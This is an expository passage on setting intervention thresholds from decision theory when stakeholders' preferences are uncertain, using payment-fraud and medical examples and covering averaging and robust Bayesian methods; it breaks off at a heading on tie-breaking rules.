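# Setting intervention thresholds when stakeholders' preferences are uncertain

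## The threshold for stepping in and the values behind it

An intervention threshold is the probability of harm above which someone who can stop a process should stop it. A doctor needs one to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and a bank needs one to decide whether to block a payment that looks like fraud. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a short formula for the threshold, based on two numbers that describe what the affected people value. The decision-maker usually knows these numbers only roughly, and there are several competing methods for choosing a threshold despite that uncertainty.

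Suppose a company is about to send out a batch of payments, and an overseer (whoever can intervene in a process on behalf of others) can hold the batch for a day. The overseer estimates the probability, p, that some of the payments are fraudulent at 0.20. The stakeholders, meaning the people whose values should count in the decision, are the company's owners and the suppliers waiting for their money. Holding the batch prevents a loss if there is fraud, but otherwise makes everyone wait a day for no benefit.

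The overseer does not know how much the stakeholders mind each of these mistakes, and has two guesses. Under the cautious hypothesis, a fraudulent run that goes out is far worse than a day's delay. Under the even hypothesis, it is only a nuisance, perhaps because an insurer refunds most of the money, while a delay would hurt suppliers who live from week to week.

### Deriving the threshold

We assign a value of 0 to a clean run that goes out on time, which is the outcome everyone wants, and −1 to a day's delay, whatever is in the run. Fraud that goes through has a value of −10 under the cautious hypothesis and −2 under the even one.

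| Hypothesis | Fraud, held | Fraud, released | Clean, held | Clean, released | B | H | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −1 | −10 | −1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Even | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

B is the stakeholders' gain from a hold when fraud was coming, and H is their loss from a hold when the run was clean. A preference hypothesis is a pair of values for B and H that might describe the stakeholders. On the cautious hypothesis, B is −1 − (−10) = 9.

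The expected utility of an action, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives, is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With probability p the hold gains B, and with probability 1 − p it loses H. Holding therefore has the higher expected utility when

pB > (1 − p)H.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + H) > H, and so the threshold is

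t = H / (H + B).

At p = 0.20, the net gain from holding is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 under the cautious hypothesis and 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 under the even hypothesis. The gain also equals (B + H)(p − t), the probability minus the threshold, multiplied by the stakes, B + H. Some treatments set the stakes to 1 for simplicity. For instance, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a correct intervention a payoff of 1 − t and a needless one −t, so the expected gain is p − t.

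Medicine has had this rule since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B). B is the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated, and H is the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated minus the utility of treating them.

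According to Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Pauker and Kassirer argued in 1975 that doctors can use their model even without exact figures, and proposed varying the figures to see whether the conclusion changes. Djulbegovic and colleagues object that the model did not explicitly account for the decision-maker's own values.

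B is the harm that intervening prevents, which is easily mistaken for the whole harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a suspected ovarian cancer. It puts the harm of a missed cancer at 95, counting cases of death or severe illness per hundred patients. A detected cancer still has a harm of 15 on that scale, so B is 80. Needless surgery has a harm of 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

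### What the utilities measure

The values in the table are utilities, which measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. The usual way to measure them is with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

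The payment run has the same structure. Holding it means a certain delay of one day, while releasing it is a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. A stakeholder who is indifferent between the two when the chance of fraud is 10% has a threshold of 0.10, so in this simple case asking for the threshold is the same as measuring the utility.

Only the relative distances between outcomes are meaningful. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply every cautious utility by 4 and add 1, the values −10, −1 and 0 become −39, −3 and 1. B is now 36 and H is 4, and the threshold is still 4/40 = 0.10. The added 1 cancels when we subtract one utility from another, and the 4 cancels in the ratio. The choice of unit therefore doesn't affect the threshold for one person, but it matters a good deal once an overseer adds up the utilities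 of different people.

A ranking of the outcomes, however, is not enough to set the threshold. The encyclopedia's article on expected utility shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. In one version, getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, so taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. In threshold terms, t has risen from 0.50 to 0.67, above the forecast probability of 0.60.

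Using any definite pair (B, H) also means assuming that the stakeholder has a settled trade-off. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires people to be able to compare every pair of options, so the overseer may sometimes not know the trade-off because the stakeholder has no precise one.

### Why a better forecast may not help

The chance of fraud is 0.20 under either hypothesis, but the overseer should hold the run if the cautious one is right and release it if the even one is. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make the same point about clinicians in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. Two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things because they weigh the harms of a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral differently.

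Evidence about payments can reduce uncertainty about the world, which concerns p, but not uncertainty about values, which concerns B and H. Suppose a long audit of past runs leaves the overseer much surer that p is 0.20 and not 0.15 or 0.30. The hypotheses still give conflicting advice, as they do at every probability between 0.10 and 0.50. A check that proved the run clean or fraudulent would resolve the conflict, since all thresholds give the same answer at 0 and at 1, but an overseer with such a check would hardly need a threshold.

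Values still matter when a test is imperfect. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to a doctor who can order a test first. The doctor withholds treatment below a lower threshold, treats above a higher one, and tests in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and, as before, on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

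The forecast can narrow the question about values. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule in reverse, starting from p and computing (1 − p)/p. This ratio is how many times worse under-acting must be than over-acting before action is justified. At 20% it is 4, so the overseer needs to judge only whether B is more than four times H, without exact figures for either.

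Nixon and colleagues give the example of a healthy woman of 40 with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms of infection, and a 6% chance of developing them. The critical ratio is about 16. They think under-treatment is probably worse for her than over-treatment, but not 16 times worse, so they would watch and wait, as current treatment recommendations advise. Rough knowledge of values is enough to decide her case, but not the payment run, where the critical ratio of 4 lies between the even ratio of 1 and the cautious ratio of 9.

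### Thresholds as exchange rates

Every threshold t, even one chosen without much thought, implies how many needless interventions are as bad as one missed harm. That number is (1 − t)/t, which equals B/H. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) interprets a threshold of 5% as treating a missed harm as 19 times as bad as a needless intervention. At 10% the number is 9, and at 50% it is 1.

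Small changes in the threshold matter most when the threshold is low. Raising it from 5% to 10% more than halves the weight on a missed harm, while raising it from 45% to 50% lowers the weight only from about 1.2 to 1. A range of thresholds that looks narrow can therefore reflect a large disagreement about how much weight a missed harm should get. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses 5% to 30% as its main range for sending a sample to an expert, and across that range the weight on a missed cancer falls from 19 to about 2.3.

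Doctors can often state the rate more easily than the threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Nine of the ten biopsies are needless, so the odds are 1 to 9 and the threshold is 10%, the same as on the cautious hypothesis. A younger patient with children at school might want a lower threshold, while an older patient who dreads invasive procedures might want a higher one.

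A threshold produced by statistical software reflects value judgements even when nobody has stated them. For the ovarian cancer model, Wynants and colleagues compare their 6% threshold with the 31% threshold that minimises misclassified patients in the data. Counting misclassifications treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. At 31%, the model misses 12 of every 100 cancers, compared with 2 at 6%, but raises far fewer false alarms.

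B and H depend on values but also on some facts, chiefly how well the intervention works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily the patient weighs the side effect against the disease. For a patient who minds the side effect twice as much, the threshold for the original drug rises to 20%. Two overseers with different thresholds may therefore disagree about the drug's effects rather than about what matters, and it is worth finding out which before asking anyone about their preferences.

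Some evidence suggests that people decide roughly this way. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases with varying ratios of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the model predicts. A version of the formula that included the physicians' intuitive reactions predicted individual choices better than the plain formula did. With 41 people and six cases each, the study supports the direction of the effect more than any particular equation.

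### Calibrating the probability and the threshold

Good decisions need both a calibrated probability, which matches observed frequencies, and a calibrated threshold, which matches the trade-off that stakeholders actually accept. Wynants and colleagues illustrate the first with cancer risk: among 100 women with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should have cancer. An overseer with perfectly calibrated fraud probabilities might still serve stakeholders badly by waiting for a probability of 0.50 before placing a hold when they would want one at 0.10.

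A biased estimate and a wrong threshold can produce the same behaviour. If the overseer's estimates run 0.10 too low, a stated threshold of 0.10 works like a threshold of 0.20. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) similarly prove that when an AI agent must decide when to hand a task to a human, a constant bias in its confidence shifts its effective threshold by the same amount.

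How much a biased forecast matters depends on the threshold. Assel and colleagues simulated a disease that affects 20% of patients and shifted a model's predictions up or down by equal amounts on the log-odds scale. They scored the results by net benefit, which counts correct interventions and subtracts needless ones, weighted by the exchange rate the threshold implies. At a 5% threshold, overestimating the risk lowered the score only from 0.1595 to 0.1583, while underestimating it lowered the score to 0.1483. At a 20% threshold, the two errors lowered the score by about the same amount. Stakeholders who set a low threshold because they fear missing a harm therefore lose much more when a forecast underestimates the risk than when it overestimates it.

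Yamin and colleagues tried to separate the two faults in a real failure. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service built on a language model, failed to recommend going to an emergency department in more than half of emergency cases. Yamin and colleagues gave the same written cases to GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and asked for the probability of an emergency in one query and a recommendation in another.

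The models' probability estimates ranked the patients well. Every model tested gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. When the prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini directed roughly 50% more true emergencies correctly, with no rise in needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from leaving the threshold unspecified.

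The high threshold explains only some of the missed emergencies. Even at the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, though the researchers could not test the service itself because that version is no longer available. Lowering a threshold also normally adds some false alarms, but here it added none, which suggests that the unprompted model applied its threshold unevenly as well as setting it too high.

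Models that ranked cases well were not necessarily well calibrated, and most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. As a practical fix, Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians state the exchange rate they want, then search a sample of reviewed cases for the cut-off that comes closest to it with a given model. This can work if clinicians can state the rate, and as long as the model's ranking stays informative and its errors stay stable.

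### Four methods for unknown preferences

An overseer who is uncertain about B and H can use four families of methods. In averaging, the overseer assigns a probability to each preference hypothesis and puts the resulting means of B and H into the formula, which gives a single threshold. Robust Bayesian analysis begins the same way, but the overseer varies the probabilities over a plausible range and checks whether the advice changes. With imprecise probability, the overseer does not commit to one set of probabilities and may leave a case undecided where the remaining hypotheses conflict. Minimax regret requires no probabilities for the hypotheses. The overseer calculates how far each action's expected utility falls short of the best action's under each hypothesis, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

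## Averaging over the preferences stakeholders might have

An overseer who cannot tell whether a payment run contains fraud assigns fraud a probability and averages over both possibilities. To handle uncertainty about stakeholders' preferences in the same way, the overseer assigns a probability to each hypothesis about those preferences, calculates each action's expected utility under each hypothesis, averages the results using those probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. Boutilier (2003) calls this average "expected expected utility". The same idea is central to the theory of games in which players do not know one another's payoffs.

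Suppose the overseer thinks the cautious and even hypotheses equally likely, and that the chance of fraud is 0.20 under both. There are then four cases:

| Run | Hypothesis | Probability | Gain from holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Cautious | 0.10 | 9 |
| Fraud | Even | 0.10 | 1 |
| Clean | Cautious | 0.40 | −1 |
| Clean | Even | 0.40 | −1 |

The average gain is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the overseer should hold the run.

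### The case for averaging

How a hold affects the stakeholders depends on whether there is fraud and how much they mind it, and the overseer knows neither. If releasing a run ruins a supplier, the supplier is just as badly off whether the overseer misjudged the probability of fraud or the damage it would do. So if probabilities are the right way to handle uncertainty about fraud, we need a reason not to use them for uncertainty about preferences too.

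Averaging also does better than the obvious shortcuts, such as acting on the likeliest hypothesis as though it were certain. With 55% on the even hypothesis, an overseer using that shortcut would release the run, which saves 0.6 if the hypothesis is right and forgoes 1.0 if it is wrong. Holding is still better on average, by 0.45 × 1.0 − 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.12. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) discusses the same shortcut for people who are unsure which moral view is correct, under the name "My Favorite Theory", and argues for averaging instead whenever averaging is possible.

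Another shortcut is to assume that everyone has the same utilities. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, blame this assumption for the blanket advice that all women over 35 should have prenatal testing. The tests detect Down's syndrome but can cause a miscarriage. In the paper's decision model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about each of those outcomes.

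There is also a formal argument for averaging. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) derives it from the standard axioms of expected utility, which require, among other things, that a person can rank any two gambles. Under each preference hypothesis, the axioms yield a utility for every outcome. Once these utilities are on a common scale, an action amounts to a gamble whose prizes are amounts of utility. Applying the axioms again to these gambles yields the average.

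The weak point is the ranking, which requires someone to compare suffering a fraud with cautious preferences to waiting a day with even ones. They must also consider gambles between the two, which nobody could play because people do not choose their preferences. Houlding accepts that this is hard. The argument concerns a person who is unsure of their own preferences, so an overseer acting for others must further assume that other people's unknown preferences should be treated the same way.

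### Only the means matter

Under any one hypothesis, the net gain from holding is pB − (1 − p)H. If p is the same under every hypothesis, the average gain is

pE[B] − (1 − p)E[H],

where E[B] and E[H] are the means of B and H across the hypotheses. Holding is better when this is positive, which gives the threshold

t = E[H] / (E[H] + E[B]).

This is the ordinary threshold formula with means in place of known values. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, E[B] is 5 and E[H] is 1, so t is 1/6, or about 0.17. At p = 0.20, the overseer only needs to judge whether E[B] is more than four times E[H].

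The same holds for one-off choices with many options and outcomes. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) points out that expected utility is linear in the utilities, because each outcome's utility enters once, multiplied by a probability. The calculation therefore needs only the mean utility of each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues call this result well known, and they find the best strategy in their prenatal model by entering mean utilities as if they were a real woman's. The rest of the distribution matters only when the overseer can learn more about preferences before acting.

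The result depends on p being the same under every hypothesis. Suppose the cautious companies are the uninsured ones, and they also guard their payments better because they have more to lose. Their chance of fraud is 0.10, while that of insured companies, which have even preferences, is 0.30. If the overseer cannot tell which kind of company it is dealing with, it still puts the overall chance of fraud at 0.20 and the mean of B at 5. But the average gain from holding is now 0.5 × (0.1 × 9 − 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 1 − 0.7) = −0.2, so the overseer should release the run. The gain is negative because most frauds happen to insured companies, which have less to lose. The overseer can account for this by using the mean of B among fraudulent runs, which is 3, instead of the mean among all runs.

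### Weighting each threshold by its stakes

The two hypotheses have thresholds of 0.10 and 0.50. Under the averaging method, the overseer should hold the run at p = 0.20. Using the midpoint of the two thresholds, 0.30, would lead the overseer to release it instead.

The stakes explain the gap. Let S be the stakes, B + H, under a given hypothesis. Because t = H/S, we can write H as S × t. If w is the probability of a hypothesis, the averaged threshold becomes

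t = Σ(w × S × t) / Σ(w × S),

where the sums run over the hypotheses and the t on the right is each hypothesis's own threshold. It is an average of the individual thresholds in which each one counts in proportion to its probability and its stakes. The cautious hypothesis has stakes of 10 and the even one stakes of 2, so the result is (0.5 × 10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.50)/(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 1/6.

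A threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so it doesn't show how much a person stands to gain or lose. At p = 0.25, cautious stakeholders gain 1.5 from a hold and even stakeholders lose 0.5. An overseer who used the plain average threshold of 0.30 would release the run, avoiding the smaller loss but giving up the larger gain. The plain average would be right if the stakes were equal under both hypotheses. Comparing stakes requires a common unit, here the loss from a day's delay, and Boutilier warns that the method's decisions are sensitive to how the utilities are represented.

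Weighting by stakes also lets an unlikely hypothesis dominate. Suppose the overseer is 99% sure of the even hypothesis but assigns 1% to the possibility that a fraud would bankrupt the suppliers, with B = 1,000. The mean of B is then about 11 and the threshold falls to 0.08, lower than under the cautious hypothesis. If that 1% were 0.1%, the threshold would be 0.33. The arithmetic is correct, but few people can tell a 1% possibility from a 0.1% one when judging what somebody else values.

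### Why more uncertainty need not mean more caution

Under averaging, an overseer who is less certain about the stakeholders' preferences should not be quicker to step in for that reason alone. With H fixed, the threshold depends only on the mean of B. If H is 1 and the mean of B is 5, the threshold is 1/6. This holds whether the overseer is certain that B is 5, thinks B is equally likely to be 1 or 9, or thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9. It also holds if there is a 90% chance that the stakeholders gain nothing from stopping a fraud and a 10% chance that B is 50.

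Part of the contrary intuition comes from thinking about thresholds instead of utilities. If an overseer moves from being sure that t is 0.30 to thinking that 0.10 and 0.50 are equally likely, the threshold calculated from the mean of B falls from 0.30 to 0.17, because that mean has risen. With H fixed at 1, a threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a B of about 2.3, while thresholds of 0.10 and 0.50 correspond to 9 and 1, with a mean of 5.

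Caution can also come from how utility depends on the uncertain quantity. Houlding imagines someone who knows apples well but has never eaten a banana. The person's liking for bananas is equally likely to be below, equal to or above their liking for apples. An apple has a utility of 1. If the banana's utility rises in equal steps with the level of liking, its mean is also 1 and the person is indifferent. If the steps get smaller, as with a logarithm, the mean is 0.9 and the person should stick to apples. If the steps grow exponentially, the mean is 3.7. Houlding calls the reluctance in the logarithmic case trial aversion. It arises because the spread in possible levels of liking lowers the mean utility.

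The payment run could work similarly. Suppose B is the square of the loss that suppliers must bear themselves, since only a large loss threatens their business. A certain loss of 3 units gives B = 9. An even chance of 2 or 4 units gives a mean B of 10, and the threshold drops from 0.10 to 0.09. The overseer should be slightly more willing to hold the run, but only because the larger loss does disproportionate harm.

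### Learning the distribution from other people's answers

The 50–50 weights used so far are made up. An overseer can do better with data on what similar people value. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) propose treating a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable, a quantity with a probability for each range of values it might take. They would estimate those probabilities from a database of utilities already measured in other people.

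The model assumes that the population contains several types of people. Within each type, the numbers that determine a person's utilities follow a bell curve, and every recorded answer includes some random error. Because nobody knows who belongs to which type, the algorithm starts from a rough guess at the curves, calculates how probable each type is for each person, re-estimates the curves from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle. It also searches for ways to split utility into parts, such as one for the type of test and another for the loss of a pregnancy, so that fewer numbers describe each person.

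The data came from a study of prenatal diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco. The women had attended a counselling session and had not yet decided which test to have, if any. Test, diagnosis, pregnancy loss, knowledge and future pregnancy combine into 108 possible outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so all 66 would have taken more than six hours. They asked about 22. The study recruited 70 women, and Chajewska and Koller used the data from the 51 who completed the interview.

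Each woman rated the outcomes twice, once using lotteries and once by placing them on a visual scale. Because these methods are known to give very different values, the researchers analysed the two sets of answers separately. In both sets, a model with three types of women fitted best, and models with several types scored well above those with only one. This supports the idea that preferences cluster, in which case a single "typical" patient would describe many women badly.

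The details of the clusters are less reliable. Chajewska and Koller say that the database is too small to reveal the true structure, and their tests on artificial data suggest that it may be far too small. When the population had two types, the algorithm needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to recover the structure of their utilities or come close. With 10 to 100 people, it always returned the same kind of structure, regardless of the true one. When Chajewska and colleagues used the same 51 women to test a method for choosing questions, they instead used a single bell curve for each outcome, with no correlations between outcomes.

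A one-off decision needs much less information from the data because it requires only the means. The mean of 51 answers has a sampling error of about a seventh of the spread between individuals, which is often small enough. More elaborate curves would not fix two other problems, however. The 19 women who dropped out of the analysis may have had different preferences, and the lottery answers and the visual scale can imply different means for the same woman.

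### Simulating uncertain weights

Health agencies often compare treatments using multi-criteria decision analysis. An analyst scores each treatment on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the criterion matters, and adds up the results. In the probabilistic version, a computer draws the weights at random thousands of times (Monte Carlo simulation) and records how often each treatment gets the highest total.

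*Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients* (Broekhuizen, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with three invented antidepressants and a placebo. Drugs A and B are established treatments with 7,000 trial patients each, while drug C is a promising new drug with only 100. The researchers built a sample of 100 patients by drawing repeatedly from an earlier patient panel. On average, these patients gave a weight of 0.46 to a rapid halving of symptoms, 0.19 to lasting recovery, 0.21 to avoiding severe side effects and 0.14 to avoiding milder ones. In each of 10,000 simulation runs, the researchers drew a new set of 100 patients from this sample, with replacement, and new values for how well each drug performs.

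Drug C had an average score of 0.54, against 0.51 for A and B and 0.15 for the placebo, and it ranked first in 73% of runs. The researchers also calculated the scores once from mean weights and mean performances, without simulation, and got the same four scores to two decimal places, as the result about means predicts. Both methods favoured drug C, but only the simulation showed how easily the ranking could be wrong.

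Broekhuizen and colleagues then tried to separate the two sources of uncertainty. When they fixed each drug's performance at its mean, C ranked first in 82% of runs. When they fixed the weights instead, C ranked first in only 59%, and they concluded that uncertainty about performance mattered more than uncertainty about preferences. The 59% is odd, because removing a source of uncertainty made the ranking less certain and shrank C's lead from 0.03 to 0.01. Fixing the weights at their means should not change the average scores, so this scenario probably used slightly different weights. The 59% is therefore weak evidence about how much uncertainty in preferences matters.

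Each run used a whole group of patients, so the 73% reflects uncertainty about the group's average weights and about the drugs. It is not the share of patients who would be best off with C, though it is easy to misread that way. The paper leaves differences between patients for future work. An agency choosing one drug for everybody can use the group average, but a doctor with a single new patient needs the kind of distribution that Chajewska and Koller estimate, at least to see how unusual that patient might be.

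The result depended more on whose preferences were averaged than on the spread around the average. Five clinical experts weighted lasting recovery at 0.69 and a rapid halving of symptoms at 0.01. With their weights, A and C tied at 0.67.

### Precise weights from vague knowledge

The main objection to averaging is that it requires a precise distribution over other people's values, which nobody knows well enough to provide. The overseer of the payment run has two guesses about the stakeholders and no data, so any definite weights, such as 50–50 instead of 35–65, are hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Probabilities for values are an especially hard case because nobody later checks what the suppliers valued, whereas fraud eventually comes to light and the overseer can compare it with the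 forecast.

There is also no neutral way to express ignorance. Suppose the overseer knows only that H is 1 and B is between 1 and 9, so the threshold is between 0.10 and 0.50. Treating every value of B as equally likely gives a mean B of 5 and an averaged threshold of 0.17. Treating every threshold as equally likely gives a mean B of about 3 and an averaged threshold of 0.25. At p = 0.20, the overseer should hold the run under the first assumption and release it under the second, even though each seems to assume nothing beyond the range.

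Bayesians, who use probabilities for every kind of uncertainty, reply that the overseer still has to decide whether the payments go out today. An overseer who refuses to state any weights and releases the run is acting like someone who thinks the cautious hypothesis less likely than the even one, and it is better to state that judgement openly so that stakeholders can dispute it. Refusing to state weights also means giving up the axiom that a person can rank any two gambles, and without that axiom, as Houlding notes, the theory may be unable to rank some of the overseer's options.

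This argument is a good reply to an overseer who hopes to avoid judgement by avoiding numbers, but it is much less convincing as a defence of any particular numbers. Having to choose at p = 0.20 gives the overseer no new evidence about the suppliers. A decision to hold the run is equally consistent with weights of 50–50, 60–40 and 90–10, so an overseer who announces 50–50 has claimed much more than the decision required.

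## Robust Bayesian analysis: varying the belief about preferences

An overseer who cannot defend 50–50 weights on the two hypotheses may still be confident that the weight on the cautious one is between 5% and 95%. Robust Bayesian analysis uses this rough knowledge. The overseer averages over the hypotheses with each plausible set of weights and trusts the resulting advice only if it is the same for every set. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

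Suppose the overseer thinks that the weight w on the cautious hypothesis is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The mean of B is 9w + (1 − w), or 1 + 8w, and H is 1 under both hypotheses, so the averaged threshold is

t = 1 / (2 + 8w).

The threshold falls from 0.278 at w = 0.2 to 0.119 at w = 0.8. If the chance of fraud, p, is 0.35, the overseer should hold the run whatever the weight, because 0.35 is above every threshold in the range. At p = 0.20 the advice is not robust, because holding gains 0.68 on average if w is 0.8 but loses 0.28 if w is 0.2. The advice changes at w = 0.375.

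Only the choice of action needs to be stable. At p = 0.35, the expected loss from releasing the run ranges from 1.26 to 2.94 depending on w, but holding always has a loss of 1, so it is always better. *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* lists three usual measures of robustness: the range of expected losses, the range of best actions, and the largest loss from using the wrong loss function. For the payment run, the range of expected losses would wrongly suggest that the decision depends on w.

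### Classes of beliefs and classes of losses

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before seeing new data. Statisticians call a set of plausible priors a class, usually written Γ (gamma). They can also vary the loss function, which is a utility function with its sign reversed, over a class of losses.

Uncertain preferences can go into either class. An overseer who treats the cautious and even hypotheses as two loss functions, without weighting them, has thresholds from 0.10 to 0.50, so the better choice is unclear even at p = 0.35. Rough weights, with w between 0.2 and 0.8, narrow the range to between 0.119 and 0.278. If the forecast p also varies between 0.30 and 0.40, holding is still better for every combination, though by only 0.08 in the least favourable one. If p could be as low as 0.25, the advice to hold would no longer be robust.

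The approach has its own axioms. Insua (1990), in *On the Foundation of Decision Making under Partial Information*, drops the assumption behind averaging that a person can rank any two gambles, but keeps others, such as that preferences are transitive. The result is a family of probability distributions and a family of utility functions. One action is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every combination of a distribution and a utility function from these families.

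An action is dominated if some other action is at least as good for every pair and strictly better for at least one, and nondominated otherwise. Holding dominates releasing at p = 0.35, while at p = 0.20 both actions are nondominated. Insua gives the example of a broker choosing among six investments whose payoffs depend on how active the market is. The broker can state only ranges for the probabilities, such as 0.20 to 0.50 for a very quiet market, and for the utilities of the payoffs. These ranges are enough to rule out two of the investments.

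A nondominated action can still be a poor choice. Suppose the overseer could hold only the larger payments, which would prevent half the loss from a fraud and cost as much as 0.6 of a day's delay. At p = 0.20, the average gains compared with releasing everything are as follows:

| Weight on cautious | Release all | Hold larger payments | Hold all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

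The partial hold is nondominated, since it beats a full hold in the first row and a full release in the second. But it is not the best of the three at any weight. Insua therefore recommends looking for actions that are both nondominated and "potentially optimal", meaning best for at least one pair in the class.

### Mixing a main belief with a share of anything

One common way to build a class starts with a single best guess. In the method that Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study, the class contains every distribution of the form

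(1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the main belief, ε is the share of it that might be wrong, and q is the "contamination", which can be any distribution from some permitted set.

If the main belief is 50–50, ε is 0.1, and q can be any pair of weights on the two hypotheses, then the weight on the cautious hypothesis runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the threshold falls from 0.179 to 0.156. A hold at p = 0.20 is therefore robust, and it remains so until ε reaches 0.25. The wider range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the weight on the cautious hypothesis corresponds to an ε of 0.6.

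The permitted set matters as much as ε. Suppose q can also include new hypotheses, with H still at 1 and B anywhere from 0 to 1,000. The same 10% contamination now gives thresholds from below 0.01 to 0.18. A hold at p = 0.20 is still robust, but a release at p = 0.15 no longer is. Berger and Berliner therefore also consider narrower sets, such as symmetric contaminations with a single peak. Ruggeri (2018), in *Bayesian Robustness*, complains that the calculations are easy for some useless classes, including contamination by any distribution, and hard for some meaningful ones.

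### What data can do when the loss function is uncertain

Arias, Hernández and colleagues (2003), in *Bayesian Robustness with Quantile Loss Functions*, start from the problem that elicitation, or finding out what people believe and prefer, may not capture their judgements accurately. They study how to estimate an unknown number when each unit of overestimation costs c₁ and each unit of underestimation costs c₂. The number has a probability of c₂/(c₁ + c₂) of being below the best estimate, a ratio with the same form as H/(H + B). In an example about the height of dykes, c₁ is 53.7 million and c₂ is 19.4 million, so the best estimate is at about the 27th percentile.

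If the ratio is uncertain, the nondominated estimates are those between the percentiles for its lowest and highest values. Arias and colleagues calculate this interval for the upper limit of a uniform distribution, with ratios from 0 to 0.8. The interval is 0.094 wide with 10 observations and 0.001 wide with 1,000. Disagreement about the ratio is just as large with 1,000 observations, but it hardly affects the estimate because the data leave so little doubt about the true upper limit.

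The payment run is a harder case because the overseer must choose between two actions, and more data about fraud will settle the choice only if it moves p outside the range of thresholds.

### Refining the class

When the advice is not robust, the first remedy is to learn more about whichever part of the class causes the disagreement. At p = 0.20, it would be enough for the overseer to learn that the weight on the cautious hypothesis is at least 0.4, since the highest threshold would then be 0.192.

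Ruggeri gives an example of how much a well-chosen question can help. A company wanted to predict its accident rate. The class of priors contained every distribution that gave a probability of 0.25 to each of four intervals. Across this class, the expected rate for 1988 ranged from 0.05 to 0.58 accidents per worker. A calculation showed which interval contributed most to the spread. Splitting that interval and assigning a probability to each part narrowed the range to 0.15 to 0.24.

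Sometimes the overseer can act on the clear cases and investigate the rest. Ruggeri describes such a policy for gas pipes in a city network. Engineers set a critical failure rate and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 20%. They replace a type of pipe if its probability of exceeding the critical rate is above 20% under every prior in the class, leave it if the probability is at most 20% under every prior, and investigate further if the priors disagree. For narrow, shallow pipes under traffic, the priors disagreed only when the critical rate was between 0.21 and 0.32 failures per kilometre per year.

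### Tie-breaking rules

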